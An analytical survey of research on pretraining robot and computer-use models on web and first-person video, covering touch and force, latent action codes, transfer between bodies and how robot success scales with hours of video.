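Standard Intelligence shows videos of FDM-1 making a gear in Blender, finding a bug in a mock banking app and driving a car, but doesn't say how often it succeeds at any of them. Its graphs compare only its own training methods and include no language-model agent. It doesn't give the model's size or say what share of the 11 million hours the model was trained on, and it doesn't separate programs in the training videos from programs new to the model. For the car, it reports how well the model predicted key presses, which is easier than driving round the block.

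The obstacle to testing FDM-1 on OSWorld may be that the benchmark gives its tasks in writing, and the model may need further training before it can follow written requests reliably. Testing capacity can't be the obstacle, because the company says it can run over a million attempts an hour on 80,000 virtual Linux desktops, and OSWorld-Verified has only 369 tasks, also on a Linux desktop.

SiliconANGLE (2026) reported Standard Intelligence's funding round on April 30. The company said then that the money would pay for "several orders of magnitude" more computing for this line of models, but it hasn't announced a successor to FDM-1 since. Its storage cluster in San Francisco can hold 90 million hours of video, about eight times the collection used for FDM-1.

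## Force, touch and bodies that differ from ours

Leaving out force loses a lot of information in video of someone handling an object, though none in screen recordings. A camera shows where the fingers are and roughly how they move, but not how hard they press, how slippery the surface is, how much the object weighs, how tense the muscles are or what the skin feels.

### Two cans that look the same

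Suppose someone holds up a drinks can between two fingers, one on each side. Each finger presses inward with a force N, and friction lets it support a weight of up to μN, where μ is higher for grippier pairs of surfaces. The can stays up if

2μN ≥ mg,

where m is its mass and g is 9.8 m/s². With μ = 0.4, a full can of 0.35 kg needs about 4.3 newtons from each finger. An empty can of 0.015 kg needs about 0.18 newtons, less by a factor of 23, and the two grips can look the same on video. If condensation halves the friction, the full can needs 8.6 newtons and the picture has hardly changed. A robot could always squeeze hard enough for a full can, but then it would crush a raspberry.

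Muscle stiffness is just as hard to see. People can tense opposing muscles so that a finger stays where it is but pushes back harder when something moves it. Many robots imitate this by treating a finger as a spring that pulls towards a target position:

F = k(x_target − x),

where x is the finger's actual position and k is the stiffness. At 1,000 newtons per metre, the finger has to aim 4.3 mm inside the surface of the full can, but only 0.18 mm inside the surface of the empty one. Hand tracking gives x, which is the surface of the can both times. So even perfect tracking wouldn't tell the robot what to aim for.

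### Brooks on touch, Goldberg on precision

In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025), Rodney Brooks argued that Figure and Tesla, which train humanoids on video of people's hands, are collecting the wrong data. Brooks has worked on robots since the 1970s. His current company makes wheeled warehouse robots, so it competes with humanoid makers for investment.

Brooks starts with speech recognition, image labelling and language models, the successes that humanoid companies hope to repeat. He points out that each one depends on earlier engineering that kept the parts of the signal people need, even though these systems seem to learn everything from raw data. Telephone engineers worked out which parts of a voice a distant listener has to hear. Cameras do something similar for sight, and writing does it for language. Nobody has a comparable way to record, send and replay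 touch, so nobody knows which parts of it a learning system should get.

Brooks also describes an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden. A woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After an anaesthetic numbed her fingertips, she fumbled, dropped matches and took four times as long. A hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, with around 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Its muscles and tendons also have sensors for stretch and force.

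The experiment shows that touch makes a big difference, but the woman did light the match, using her eyes, the feeling left in the rest of her hand and a lifetime of handling things. A robot trained on video doesn't have that experience. The historical argument is weaker, because people have no long tradition of recording motor commands either, and robots learn from them well enough.

Ken Goldberg, a Berkeley roboticist who co-founded the package-sorting company Ambi Robotics, is more concerned with precision. In *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (2025), he writes that software can track hands and objects in a video approximately, but that recovering their exact 3D motion from 2D footage is a "Grand Challenge" he doesn't expect anyone to solve in the foreseeable future. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water.

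When software estimates a hand's distance from a single camera, a wrong assumption about the hand's size can cause a much larger error than a small mistake in measuring the image. Suppose a hand 8 cm wide, half a metre from the camera, covers 160 pixels. If the software misjudges that width by one pixel, it misjudges the distance by about 3 mm. If the hand is really 9 cm wide and the software assumes 8, the error is more than 5 cm. A second camera or a depth sensor removes much of this problem, but most web video comes from a single lens.

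Goldberg's objection therefore applies much more to YouTube than to footage recorded for robots. The hand tracking that Kareer and colleagues used was good enough to help a robot sort eggs. Like Levine, Goldberg would rather get data from robots that already do paid work. He says that Ambi's machines gathered 22 years of data in four years.

### Seeing force

One reply to Brooks is that force is partly visible, since pressure dents a cushion and flattens a fingertip. *EgoPHI* (2026) cites earlier work that inferred forces from the movement of people and objects and, in surgery, from visible deformation. *HOForce* (2026) fits a physical simulation to depth-camera footage, so the inferred forces must explain how the objects moved.

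The can's motion doesn't show exactly how hard the fingers squeeze it, though. If the can accelerates upwards at a rate a, the fingers must be lifting it with a total force of m(g + a), which anyone who knows its mass m can calculate. But the two inward squeezes cancel out and don't move the can, so its motion gives only the minimum squeeze needed to stop it slipping, and only if the coefficient of friction μ is also known. Any further evidence of how hard the fingers are squeezing has to come from how the fingertips look.

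A model can learn to read such signs from video of people wearing pressure-sensing gloves. In *EgoTac*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained one on 5.7 million images with touch labels. In familiar settings, its average error was 0.056 newtons at points where the hand was touching something. The model divides each hand into 778 points, so these small errors can add up across a fingertip. Its F1 score for locating contact (1 is perfect) was over 0.70 on familiar datasets, but only 0.44 and 0.29 on two unfamiliar ones. Labels that showed only where hands touched things weren't enough to teach the model how hard the hands pressed.

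To be useful to robots, predicted touch must be good enough to act on. In *Ego2Contact*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a predictor on human video with glove readings, adapted it to a simulated robot hand, and gave its predictions to the policy controlling the hand.

| Simulated task | No touch | Touch predicted from video | Measured touch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing a pen cap | 0% | 1% | 95% |
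| Sliding a lever | 84% | 89% | 98% |
| Turning a bottle cap | 64% | 71% | 74% |
| Handing over an object | 29% | 33% | 49% |

The pen cap task is the clearest evidence for Brooks's argument in these experiments. The hand hides the points of contact from the camera, so the predictor gets almost no information about them, while real touch nearly solves the task.

On real robot hands, Yang and colleagues used the touch predictions only to label training demonstrations. A policy trained without touch succeeded in 11 of 40 attempts, one trained with predicted touch in 18 and one trained with measured touch in 22. The gain may be partly artificial, because all three policies received real glove readings during the test. The policy trained without touch had been trained with only zeros in their place, so the real readings could have worsened its performance.

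### Adding touch later

Another reply is Jang's hypothesis that a model trained on a lot of video will need only a little touch data. Touch data is scarce. *TouchSight* (2026) describes touch-sensing gloves that cover the whole palm as rare, expensive and quick to wear out. *EgoTac* has about 36 hours of glove recordings, while Human-1M has a million hours of video.

The results so far are encouraging. *VTAM* (2026) adapts a pretrained video model to touch using only demonstrations of the task, with no separate touch pretraining. *VT-WAM* (2026) starts from a vision-based world-action model and trains it to predict how the robot's touch sensors will deform as well as what its cameras will show. Success rose from 45% to 72% across six tasks that depend on contact, and from 33% to 62% on plug insertion, tube insertion and card swiping.

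How a model uses touch seems to matter a lot. On the other three tasks in *VT-WAM*, a comparison model that took touch only as an extra input scored 33%, while π0.5, a vision-language-action model without touch, scored 37%.

These experiments show that adding touch late in training can help. To confirm Jang's hypothesis, researchers would also have to show that the same robot needs more touch data without video pretraining.

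The third reply is that a robot doesn't need to learn grip force from anyone. A feedback controller can check for slipping many times a second and tighten the fingers until it stops, so the model trained on video only has to decide to pick up the can. This answers the can example well, because the robot can measure the force it needs once it is gripping the can. It helps less with the match, where touch has to guide how the fingers turn the match as well as how hard they hold it.

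*TacPAC* (2026) combines this kind of correction with prediction. Its model predicts what the robot's touch sensors should register and adjusts the movement as it happens. It succeeded in 64% of attempts at five real tasks, compared with 28% for a world-action model using vision alone and 36% for π0.5. A policy that reacted to touch without a world model succeeded in 22%, so fast reactions alone don't seem to be enough.

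Brooks seems right that touch matters, since the successful robots all had touch sensors. His argument is weaker against starting with video, because touch can be added later. Even with touch, the best of these robots still fail at least a quarter of the time on tasks like plugging something in, so the problem isn't solved.

### A different body needs a different plan

Even a robot with a full sense of touch would often have to do the job differently from a person. In Jang's credit-card example, the gripper has to drag the card to the edge of the table.

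To drag the card, the gripper presses down on it with a force N. The gripper's friction on the card, at most μ_gripper N, has to exceed the table's friction on the card, μ_table(N + mg). A card weighs about 5 grams, so the mg term is negligible, and the gripper's pads need a higher coefficient of friction with the card than the table has. No video of people picking up cards by hand would show this requirement.

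*LD4WAM* (2026) divides attempts to bridge this embodiment gap into two groups. Some developers convert human movements directly into robot movements, which requires closely matched viewpoints, speeds and joints, and fails for grippers or dexterous hands. Others use human video only to pretrain the model's general representation of how scenes change, and the model then learns the robot's movements from limited robot data.

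Jang reports results from DreamZero that favour the second approach. Adding 10 to 20 minutes of video from people or from a different robot, without action labels, improved its performance by more than 42% in relative terms. Half an hour of play data was enough to adapt the model to a new robot. Both results depended on similar camera viewpoints, which most web video lacks.

### How a model invents an action code

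Latent actions might avoid part of the embodiment gap. If a code describes what changed in the scene, a hand and a gripper that both tip a kettle could share it. A latent action model has three parts:

1. An encoder looks at two frames, o and o′, and produces a code z = E(o, o′). For the kettle, it compares a level spout with a lowered one.
2. A bottleneck keeps the code small, for instance 128 numbers or one entry from a short list, so that the encoder can't simply copy the second frame into it.
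3. A frame predictor receives the first frame and the code, and tries to produce the second frame, ô′ = P(o, z). Training reduces the error ‖ô′ − o′‖².

The encoder needs the next frame, which a robot doesn't have yet when it chooses an action. In the usual method, as *Segment to Focus* (2026) describes it, the developer therefore uses the encoder to label all the videos with codes and trains a policy to predict the code from the current frame. The developer then trains a decoder to turn codes into motor commands, using a small set of recordings with logged actions.

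Nothing in this procedure tells the encoder to look for actions.

### When head movements fill the code

In first-person video, a cup can move across the picture because a hand pushed it or because the camera wearer turned their head. Knowing about either movement helps a model predict the next frame. In *What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?*, Zhang, Pearce and colleagues (2025) proved that the latent action code in a simplified linear model captures whichever changes vary most, whatever causes them.

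Suppose the code has room for one number, hand movements change the picture with a variance of 1, and head movements change it with a variance of 4. The predictor's error is 4 if the code stores the hand movement but only 1 if it stores the head movement, so training leads the code to store the head movement. In the group's simulations, action labels on 1% of the data were enough to correct this.

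Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors*, found the same problem in simulated walking and running figures. They added moving backgrounds, colour changes and a shaking camera. A standard latent action method then did worse than behaviour cloning trained only on the few labelled recordings, even though the latent action method also had thousands of unlabelled ones.

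To address this, Nikulin and colleagues used the labels while the model was learning its codes, and not only to train the decoder. With labels on 2.5% of the data, this improved performance about 4.2 times, to 44% of what cloning achieved with every action labelled. They also tested a tighter bottleneck, which is supposed to force the model to focus on actions. Shrinking the code from 8,192 numbers to 64 reduced performance by 63% without early labels and by 16% with them.

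A small percentage can still be a lot of data. If the same 2.5% share applied to a million hours of video, which is far from certain, it would be 25,000 hours, slightly more than all the teleoperated robot data in GR00T 2. Developers also have to use something like hand tracking as the labels for human video.

Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EgoLAM*, did this with real first-person footage. They first tested how badly camera movement affects existing codes by warping a copy of a single frame, as if the camera had moved while everything in the scene stayed still. In seven of the eight models they trained, this simulated camera movement changed the code at least as much as a typical pair of real frames did.

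The eighth model was their own. They trained it so that the wearer's wrist movement could be recovered from its code, and gave its frame predictor the camera's movement separately so the code didn't have to include it. This only partly solved the problem, since the warp still changed the code 77% as much as real frames did. But the code accounted for 53% of the variation in wrist movement, compared with 43% for the next best model and 11% for LAPA, the model that Lee and colleagues tested. Simulated robot arms pretrained on these codes succeeded in 79% of attempts, compared with 51% with behaviour cloning alone.

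Other groups try to learn without action labels. *World Action Learning via Interaction-Centric Spectral Latent Guidance* (2026) uses the fact that a turning head shifts the whole picture, while a moving hand changes only part of it. *CLAW* (2026) penalises codes that carry information about the next frame's appearance, though its model can still generate futures that would never happen in the real world. *ActiveMimic* (2026) treats head movement as an action worth learning. This makes sense for a robot that can turn its own camera, since people look at a shelf before they reach for it.

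It is less clear that cleaner codes would carry over between bodies. *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild* (2026) found that codes from varied web video mostly describe where in the picture something changed, relative to the camera. A small controller could still translate known actions into those codes well enough for planning. But when Nikulin and colleagues pretrained on three kinds of simulated body and switched to a fourth, the result, even with the early labels, was no better than training from scratch to imitate the fourth body's labelled recordings.

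## What general web video has done for robots

Developers who start from general web video usually take a model that has learned to predict ordinary internet footage and train it further on robot recordings with logged actions, rather than trying to invent action codes. Only the second stage has to connect pictures to motor commands. Several groups have tried this on real robots, and their results fairly consistently suggest that web video lets a robot learn a job from fewer demonstrations. There is less evidence that it lets a robot do jobs nobody demonstrated.

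### From predicted video to movement

DreamZero, the world-action model from Jang's group at NVIDIA, began as Wan 2.1, a 14-billion-parameter model that turns a still image into a video clip. Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, split its job into two factors. Slightly simplified, they are

p(o′, a | o, c) = p(o′ | o, c) · p(a | o, o′),

where o is what the robot has seen so far, c is the instruction, o′ is the next stretch of video and a is the movement that goes with it. The first factor is video prediction, which Wan had already learned from the web. The second is an inverse dynamics model. Told to pour from a kettle, the model imagines its gripper tipping the kettle and works out which commands would produce those pictures. One network learns both factors together, from about 500 hours of teleoperation.

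The robot acts on each prediction for up to 1.6 seconds. The model then replaces its predicted frames with real camera frames, so errors in the video don't build up from one prediction to the next. Each prediction at first took 5.7 seconds to compute, which was a serious obstacle, but the group eventually cut that to 0.15 seconds on recent NVIDIA hardware.

*V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) separates the two stages more sharply. It froze the video encoder after pretraining and trained a new, much smaller predictor on under 62 hours of robot recordings from DROID, an open dataset. The paper calls these recordings unlabelled, but the predictor does receive the arm's actions. The system then planned movements for robot arms in two labs that had supplied none of the training data, using one ordinary camera and pictures of the goal. Li, who writes a personal blog on AI, gives its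 success rate at picking up and putting down unfamiliar objects as 65% to 80%. Li concludes that video taught the robot to see but not to act. That seems about right for this system, which learned the effects of its own commands only from the robot recordings.

### Rhoda's test: web video against demonstrations

Rhoda AI has the most direct evidence on how much web video contributes. RoboPapers' *Causal Video Models Are Data-Efficient Robot Policy Learners* reports that the company's base model trained on hundreds of years of video and can adapt to a new task with as little as 20 hours of robot data. Even 200 years of video would be about 1.75 million hours, nearly 90,000 times as much as the robot data. But that ratio doesn't show whether a tenth of the video would have worked as well.

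Rhoda's September 2026 study, *Does Scaling Web-Video Pre-training Help Real Robots Do Real Work?*, tested seven checkpoints (saved versions) of the company's model on one industrial task. The checkpoints differed in size and in the amount of computing used for pretraining. The better a checkpoint predicted web video that it hadn't seen in training, the better the robot performed.

If this holds up, robot companies could use the error on unseen video to judge whether a model is improving, without running a robot each time. Language-model companies have long used the error on unseen text this way. DreamZero is consistent with this. It found that larger video models produced better predictions and better robot behaviour, and that most failures happened because the predicted video showed a bad plan, which the robot then carried out faithfully.

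Seven checkpoints is a small sample, though. Larger models with more training tend to be better at almost everything, so the correlation doesn't prove that what they learned about the world from web video made the difference.

Rhoda's second result is more informative. Rhoda compared models pretrained with three different compute budgets, varying the number of robot demonstrations. The three models ended within 8 percentage points of each other when trained on all the demonstrations, but the best and worst were 31 points apart when trained on a quarter of them.

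A simple calculation shows how one cause could produce both gaps. Suppose success rises towards a ceiling of 90% as demonstrations accumulate, with each new one adding less than the last, and suppose extra pretraining acts exactly like a stock of extra demonstrations:

success = 90% × (1 − e^(−(D + V)/0.55)).

D is the share of the demonstrations the robot gets, and V is the value of the extra pretraining in the same units. The scores below are invented to fit Rhoda's two gaps.

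| | All demonstrations (D = 1) | A quarter (D = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| Least pretraining (V = 0) | 75% | 33% |
| Most pretraining (V = 0.43) | 83% | 64% |
| Gap | 8 points | 31 points |

In this example, the extra pretraining is worth 43% of the demonstration set. It helps a great deal when the robot has only a quarter of the set but little when it has all of it, and it doesn't raise the best performance the robot can reach. If web video had taught the robot something that demonstrations couldn't, the robot with extra pretraining should have stayed well ahead of the one without it, however many demonstrations Rhoda added.

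So in this study, web video does more to reduce the number of demonstrations a robot needs than to raise its best performance. That is still valuable, because a company that needs a quarter as many demonstrations can afford to teach its robots more jobs.

The finding is less certain than the two gaps make it look. The 31-point difference has a p-value of 0.07, which means that if the compute budget made no difference, a result at least this strong would occur by chance about one time in fourteen. The gap with all the demonstrations may be small because of the choice of task. If the full set already takes a robot close to a perfect score, better pretraining can't raise the score much, though it might on a harder task. The test also covered only one task, and the company that ran it has a product that depends on the answer.

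Web video also reduced the need for robot demonstrations in mimic-video, a robot policy built on a video generator. The policy needed roughly a tenth as much robot data as a conventional vision-language-action design to achieve comparable results.

When DreamZero was trained further on single tasks, its advantage over the best vision-language-action models also appeared where demonstrations were scarcest. It did much better than those models on packing fruit, with only 12 hours of demonstrations, and about as well on folding shirts, with 33 hours, and clearing tables, with 40 hours. However, the experiments weren't designed to test the effect of scarce demonstrations, the tasks differ in other ways, and three tasks with ten attempts each can't establish a trend.

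### Jobs missing from the robot data

None of this tests the weak form of the claim properly, because the robots had demonstrations of the job they were tested on. DreamZero comes closest. Ye and colleagues compared it with two vision-language-action models, GR00T N1.6 and π0.5, in places and with objects that were new to the robot. They tested one version of each that had already trained on thousands of hours of data from various robots, and another that started from a model trained only on pictures and text. All of these versions then trained on the same 500 hours of data as DreamZero. The scores are average progress through the task, from 80 attempts per model in each row.

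| | DreamZero | Best rival with earlier robot training | Rivals without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten tasks in the 500 hours | 62.2% | 27.4% | near zero |
| Ten tasks missing from them | 39.5% | 16.3% | under 1% |

DreamZero made 85.7% progress on taking a hat off a mannequin and 59.2% on shaking hands. The group's definition of a new task is fairly generous, since it includes folding socks for a robot that has already folded shirts. But the same definition applied to the other models, which received some of their partial credit for just reaching for an object and trying to grasp it, as they often did whatever the instruction.

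The progress scores also make DreamZero look more capable than it is. In a separate test on a Franka arm, DreamZero was trained on the DROID dataset and attempted 20 tasks whose verbs were missing from that data. It averaged 49% progress but finished only 9 of 40 attempts, compared with 5 for GR00T N1.6 and 3 for π0.5. Jang, who co-led the project, calls this unreliable stage the "AI Slop" phase.

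The last column of the table is the most useful evidence for video pretraining. The rival models in that column were trained on exactly the same robot data as DreamZero, but were pretrained on still images and text instead of video. DreamZero did far better, and this comparison is close to the control needed to test the weak form.

The comparison isn't quite clean. DreamZero kept predicting video while it learned from the robot data, and the models it was compared with didn't, so some of the gain may come from that extra training signal rather than from Wan's web pretraining. All the models trained for the same number of steps, with the same number of examples per step, but each step takes much more computing in a 14-billion-parameter model than in models several times smaller, and that doesn't include the computing used to pretrain Wan. A fair control would be an identical network that predicts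 video during robot training but has not been pretrained on web video.

A few minutes of unlabelled video of people or another robot improved DreamZero's score on unseen tasks by 42% in relative terms. That is about 17 percentage points if the starting score was near the 39.5% in the table. The footage was recorded for the experiment, so the result isn't evidence about web video itself. It does suggest that a model well grounded in web video can learn a new task from very little footage, provided the footage shows the right thing.

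*Large Video Planner*, from a university group at the Kempner Institute, reports a similar result with a less direct method. Its model generates a video of the whole task, which a robot then follows. In a test of the videos alone, 59.3% showed the task completed, compared with 39.3% for the next-best model. The full system also ran on a Franka arm and a G1 humanoid with a dexterous hand, and completed tasks that were not in its training data, such as scooping coffee beans and tearing off clear tape. However, the 59.3% measures only the video plans, and DreamZero's results on the Franka arm show that a robot can fall far short of completing a task.

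### Does it have to be web video?

Runway's *Introducing Praxis-1* (2026) compares web video with robot video as pretraining data. Runway pretrained models from scratch on up to 1,000 hours of one or the other, fine-tuned them, and measured how far from the target the robot put an object down. The average error was 16.1 cm with web video and 16.0 cm with video of teleoperated robots. Runway concludes that the two are equally good.

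The chart supports a weaker conclusion. *Runway Praxis-1* (2026), a post on a Korean PyTorch forum, reads the chart as showing that the robot's aiming error fell only from about 18 cm with 10 hours of video to about 16 cm with 1,000 hours. If neither kind of video helps much, the two will produce similar errors. An error of 16 cm is more than twice the width of a tennis ball, the object in Runway's opening demonstration, so these models were far from competent. The experiment would be much more convincing if web video still kept up at 100,000 hours.

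The finished Praxis-1, which has 27 billion parameters, is stronger. Runway's *Praxis-1 Is Now Available* (2026) reports that it succeeded in 46.2% of 1,200 attempts on RoboLab-120, an NVIDIA benchmark. FLUX 3 Action came next with 42.9%, while NVIDIA's own Cosmos3 Nano scored 36.8% and π0.5 scored 28.0%.

Praxis-1's lead over FLUX 3 Action could be luck, since the margin of error on the difference is about 4 points, but its lead over π0.5 is too large to be luck. But a leaderboard compares finished products that differ in size, design and robot data as well as in pretraining, so it doesn't show how much of Praxis-1's score came from web video. Runway also fine-tuned the model for Google's RT-1 robot, which was missing from its earlier training, and the model succeeded in 80.0% of simulated attempts. The original RT-1 policy scored 52.4%, but it dates from 2022.

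In a field test, the humanoid maker Noble Machines gave Praxis-1 half an hour of examples of handling warehouse planks. According to O'Shei, Praxis-1 then cleared a disordered pile six times out of ten. That is impressive after so little training, but too unreliable for warehouse use.

NVIDIA ran a better controlled comparison on RoboLab, which shows that robot data still matters a good deal after video pretraining. It trained two versions of its Cosmos 3 model on DROID with the same recipe, data and compute. The one that started from the base model scored 28.1%, and the one that started from a version also trained on action data from many domains scored 36.8%. The difference NVIDIA describes between the two starting points is the action data, though it takes the result as evidence for its architecture.

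The 28.1% result is level with that of π0.5, which had been trained on a large and varied set of robot data before this task. Video pretraining may have made up for the lack of such data, as it seems to have done in Rhoda's study, but the two systems differ too much for this to be more than a guess. Adding action data raised the result by almost 9 points.

### Which web video, and compared with what?

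"Internet video" in these projects is rarely a random sample of the internet. The video collection for V-JEPA 2 contains about 1.7 million hours before filtering, nearly all of it general YouTube footage. But Assran and colleagues drew only 18.8% of their training samples from that footage, compared with 31.8% from tutorials, 25% from still images, and 5.6% from just 168 hours of short clips filmed from the actor's viewpoint.

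They also filtered the YouTube footage, keeping scenes that resembled several smaller datasets, most of them of people doing things. A model trained on the filtered version scored 1.4 points higher on recognising objects and movements than one trained on the unfiltered version. Increasing the training data from 2 million to 22 million videos and images added 1.0 point. Choosing the right footage therefore helped at least as much as adding a lot more of it, which favours Jang's doubts about landscape footage over Rhoda's confidence in footage of waves. However, the tests came partly from the same datasets that guided the filtering, so some improvement was to be expected, and these tests did not involve a robot.

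The paper on LingBot-VA 2.0, a newer world-action model, questions whether general video prediction is the right foundation at all. It argues that predicting web footage doesn't teach a model how actions change the world, so knowledge of control still has to come from expensive robot data. Many video generators also learn to fill gaps in a clip from the frames before and after, but a robot can't see future frames. DreamZero was built to predict forwards from past frames for related reasons, but it still needed its 500 hours of teleoperation.

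Every system here needed robot data. V-JEPA 2 used only 62 hours, and Praxis-1 needed only half an hour for the planks, but the half hour came after whatever robot data Praxis-1 had already been trained on. These results still give the weak form some support, mainly because DreamZero made progress on tasks that its robot data lacked.

Investors should want web-video pretraining compared with other uses of the same money. Rhoda's study shows that more web-video pretraining can be better than less, but not that the computing was better spent on web video than on simulation, images and text, or first-person footage, or that getting the same improvement from more demonstrations would have cost more. Most of the numbers also come from the companies that developed the models. Anyone can download DreamZero and Praxis-1 and repeat the robot tests, but few outsiders have the budget to repeat the pretraining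 without the web video.

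## What first-person human video has done for robots

During 2026, several groups pretrained robot models on thousands of hours of first-person video, and most report that robots keep improving as the hours of video increase. This footage is much closer to robot data than a typical YouTube clip. The camera sits roughly where a robot's head camera would, and the hands stay in view. Software usually adds an estimate of how the hands moved and a written description of each step, which give a model much more to learn from than the video alone.

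### What the labels add

*ZimaBlue* (2026), from a research group at the Chinese retailer JD.com, gives another reason to prefer first-person video to general web video. Web video contains animation, visual effects and cuts, which may weaken what a model learns about real physics.

Robot recordings avoid this problem, but there are few of them. In *HumanScale*, Ma, Bi and colleagues (2026) estimate the public supply at about 20,000 hours. Even a low-cost teleoperation station costs about $20,000. In the paper's comparison of two-hour samples, people also moved more smoothly than teleoperated robots, paused less and handled a wider range of objects.

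*EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026) shows how such footage becomes training data. Software locates 21 points on each hand and estimates the camera's position, so that head movement isn't mistaken for arm movement. The wrist label is W_0⁻¹W_t, the wrist's movement since the start of a short clip, where W_0 and W_t are its position and orientation at the start and at time t. The software also converts the finger positions into joint angles for a robot hand with 22 joints. Training on these labels is behaviour cloning with a person as the demonstrator. When the researchers kept the wrist labels but dropped the finger labels, the robots often gripped tools too weakly or closed their hands too early.

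In *Open-HumanWAM*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether video alone would have been enough. They pretrained two models on the same 1,000 hours of footage. One predicted only video, and the other also predicted hand movements for about half of the footage. They then trained both on 50 tasks for a simulated two-armed robot, with 50 demonstrations per task.

| Simulated test | Video only | With hand movements |
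|---|---|---|
| Same scene as the demonstrations | 70.4% | 75.2% |
| New backgrounds and table textures | 13.0% | 34.8% |
| New lighting, clutter and table height as well | 3.6% | 16.3% |

A model with no first-person pretraining scored 69.5% in the familiar scene, so the unlabelled video added almost nothing there. Longer pretraining on that video didn't help in the new scenes either.

The results from *ZimaBlue* suggest the opposite. Its robots improved a great deal even though its first stage learns from video and instructions without hand labels. But it used at least 60 times as much video, plus 6,000 hours of robot data to connect that video to actions, and unlabelled footage may need both.

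Labels for hand positions seem to matter more than whether someone recorded the video for training. About 41,000 of the 50,000 hours in Open-HumanWAM are first-person clips from the internet, and software estimated the hand positions afterwards. So internet video can work if it is first-person and shows the hands, but researchers discard much of it. Ma and colleagues had already selected for first-person footage when they cut 104,000 hours to 50,000. Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *EgoStudy*, kept about 1,850 of 18,000 hours.

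### What each doubling buys

Zheng and colleagues pretrained five models on between 1,000 and 20,000 hours, and measured how badly each one predicted hand and wrist movements in human videos it hadn't seen. The errors fit the formula

L = 0.024 − 0.003 ln D,

where L is the error and D is the amount of video. This is a log-linear law, which means that multiplying the data by a given factor always lowers the error by the same amount. Doubling D adds about 0.69 to ln D, so each doubling lowers the error by about 0.002. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 hours helps as much as going from 10,000 to 20,000, and takes a tenth as much new video.

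The line accounts for 99.83% of the variation in the five errors (R² = 0.9983), but it can't continue forever. The paper gives D in hours, which would make the error negative beyond about 3,000 hours, so D is presumably in thousands of hours. Even then, the line reaches zero error at roughly 3 million hours. No model will predict people perfectly, so the gains have to slow down before that, well short of the 100 million hours Jang wants.

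*UniWAM* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar law, L = 0.03205 − 0.00302 ln D, with an R² of 0.983. D counts robot and human hours together, up to about 10,000, so the formula doesn't isolate the value of human video. L would reach zero at about 41,000 hours, only about four times the data used.

In EgoScale, lower prediction error came with better robot performance. The average score on tasks such as sorting cards and unscrewing bottle caps rose from 30% for models trained on 1,000 hours of human video to 71% for those trained on 20,000, with further training on 20 to 100 robot demonstrations per task in both cases. The score gives partial credit, such as 40% for picking up a pair of tongs. Dividing the gain by the number of doublings in video hours gives a rough improvement per doubling, which can also be calculated for the other studies.

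| Study and test | Hours of video | Score | Points per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| EgoScale, five tasks | 1,000 to 20,000 | 30% to 71% | 9.5 |
| LAPT-Scale, three tasks | 1,000 to 5,000 | 63.3% to 85.0% | 9.3 |
| ZimaBlue, new tasks | 60,000 to 120,000 | 66.9% to 77.8% | 10.9 |
| Dyna Robotics, 14 tasks | 1,000 to 1 million | 20% to 53% | 3.3 |
| Open-HumanWAM, new backgrounds | 100 to 50,000 | 49.1% to 73.2% | 2.7 |
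| Open-HumanWAM, fully randomised scenes | 100 to 50,000 | 21.5% to 42.9% | 2.4 |
| EgoStudy, two types of model | 18 to 1,850 | 38.3% to 43.8%, and 39.6% to 45.4% | 0.8 to 0.9 |

These tests differ too much for the last column to rank the methods, but it does show that later gains take far more video. On new backgrounds in Open-HumanWAM, the first 100 hours of human video raised success from 29.2% to 49.1%, and the next 49,900 hours raised it to 73.2%. If the trend continued, reaching 90% would take about 4 million hours on new backgrounds and about 40 billion hours in the fully randomised scenes, which is many times the total length of all videos on YouTube.

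Ma and colleagues added wrist cameras and a short extra stage of training on human video filmed with such cameras, and doubled the training on the robot demonstrations. Success in the randomised scenes rose from 42.9% to 68.9%, with almost the same amount of human video and no more demonstrations. This was a bigger gain than they got from increasing the video 500-fold.

Average performance can also improve smoothly while performance on a particular task changes abruptly, so the average is a poor guide to when that task will start to work. Dyna Robotics (2026) says its robots improve smoothly and predictably with every added hour of human data. But according to Topic Queue, the company's robot never turned a key in a lockbox with up to 100,000 hours of pretraining video, then succeeded 90% of the time with a million hours.

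### Variety counts as well as hours

Ma and colleagues also compared two ways of collecting more video. In one series, the number of tasks and places grew with the hours of video, from 62 tasks at 100 hours to 2,288 tasks at 5,000 hours. In the other, even the 100-hour set covered all 2,288 tasks. Success rose faster in the first series, and they conclude that developers should increase variety along with hours.

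Both series end with the same 5,000 hours, however, so a steeper line just means a lower starting point. The robot learned more from 100 hours of video covering 2,288 tasks than from 100 hours covering 62 tasks. This supports recording many people briefly over recording a few people for their whole lives.

EgoStudy found that using a single dataset of tabletop tasks, rather than a mixture of sources of about the same size, made the error in predicting a robot's wrist position 2.8 to 5.7 times as large. Detailed captions worked better than two-word ones, such as a verb and an object, and clips that showed a complete action worked better than unsplit recordings. Preparing human data in these ways makes it more useful, but takes more work than simply downloading video.

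### When more video didn't help

Yuan and colleagues kept the robot data fixed at about 354 hours and increased the human data a hundredfold. Errors in predicting where the robot's wrist should move fell by 10% to 20%, but errors in wrist rotation and finger position didn't fall consistently. The robot completed 13 or 14 more tasks out of 240 attempts, which could partly be luck.

This seems to conflict with EgoScale, whose robots improved at tasks that need careful finger movements. One possible reason is that EgoScale had more than ten times as much human video. Another is that Yuan and colleagues used fingertip positions as labels. Zheng and colleagues had found these less reliable than joint angles, because a small error in a fingertip's position can produce an impossible hand pose.

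*LAPT-Scale* (Xiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found a more worrying pattern when comparing tracked hand movements with latent actions. Each model then trained on 250 hours of robot data and 50 demonstrations per task. The table shows average success on three real tasks.

| Labels used in pretraining | No human video | 1,000 hours | 3,000 hours | 5,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracked hand movements | 55.0% | 58.3% | 75.0% | 55.0% |
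| DreamDojo's latent actions | 55.0% | 61.7% | 75.0% | 76.7% |
| LAPT-Scale's latent actions | 55.0% | 63.3% | 80.0% | 85.0% |

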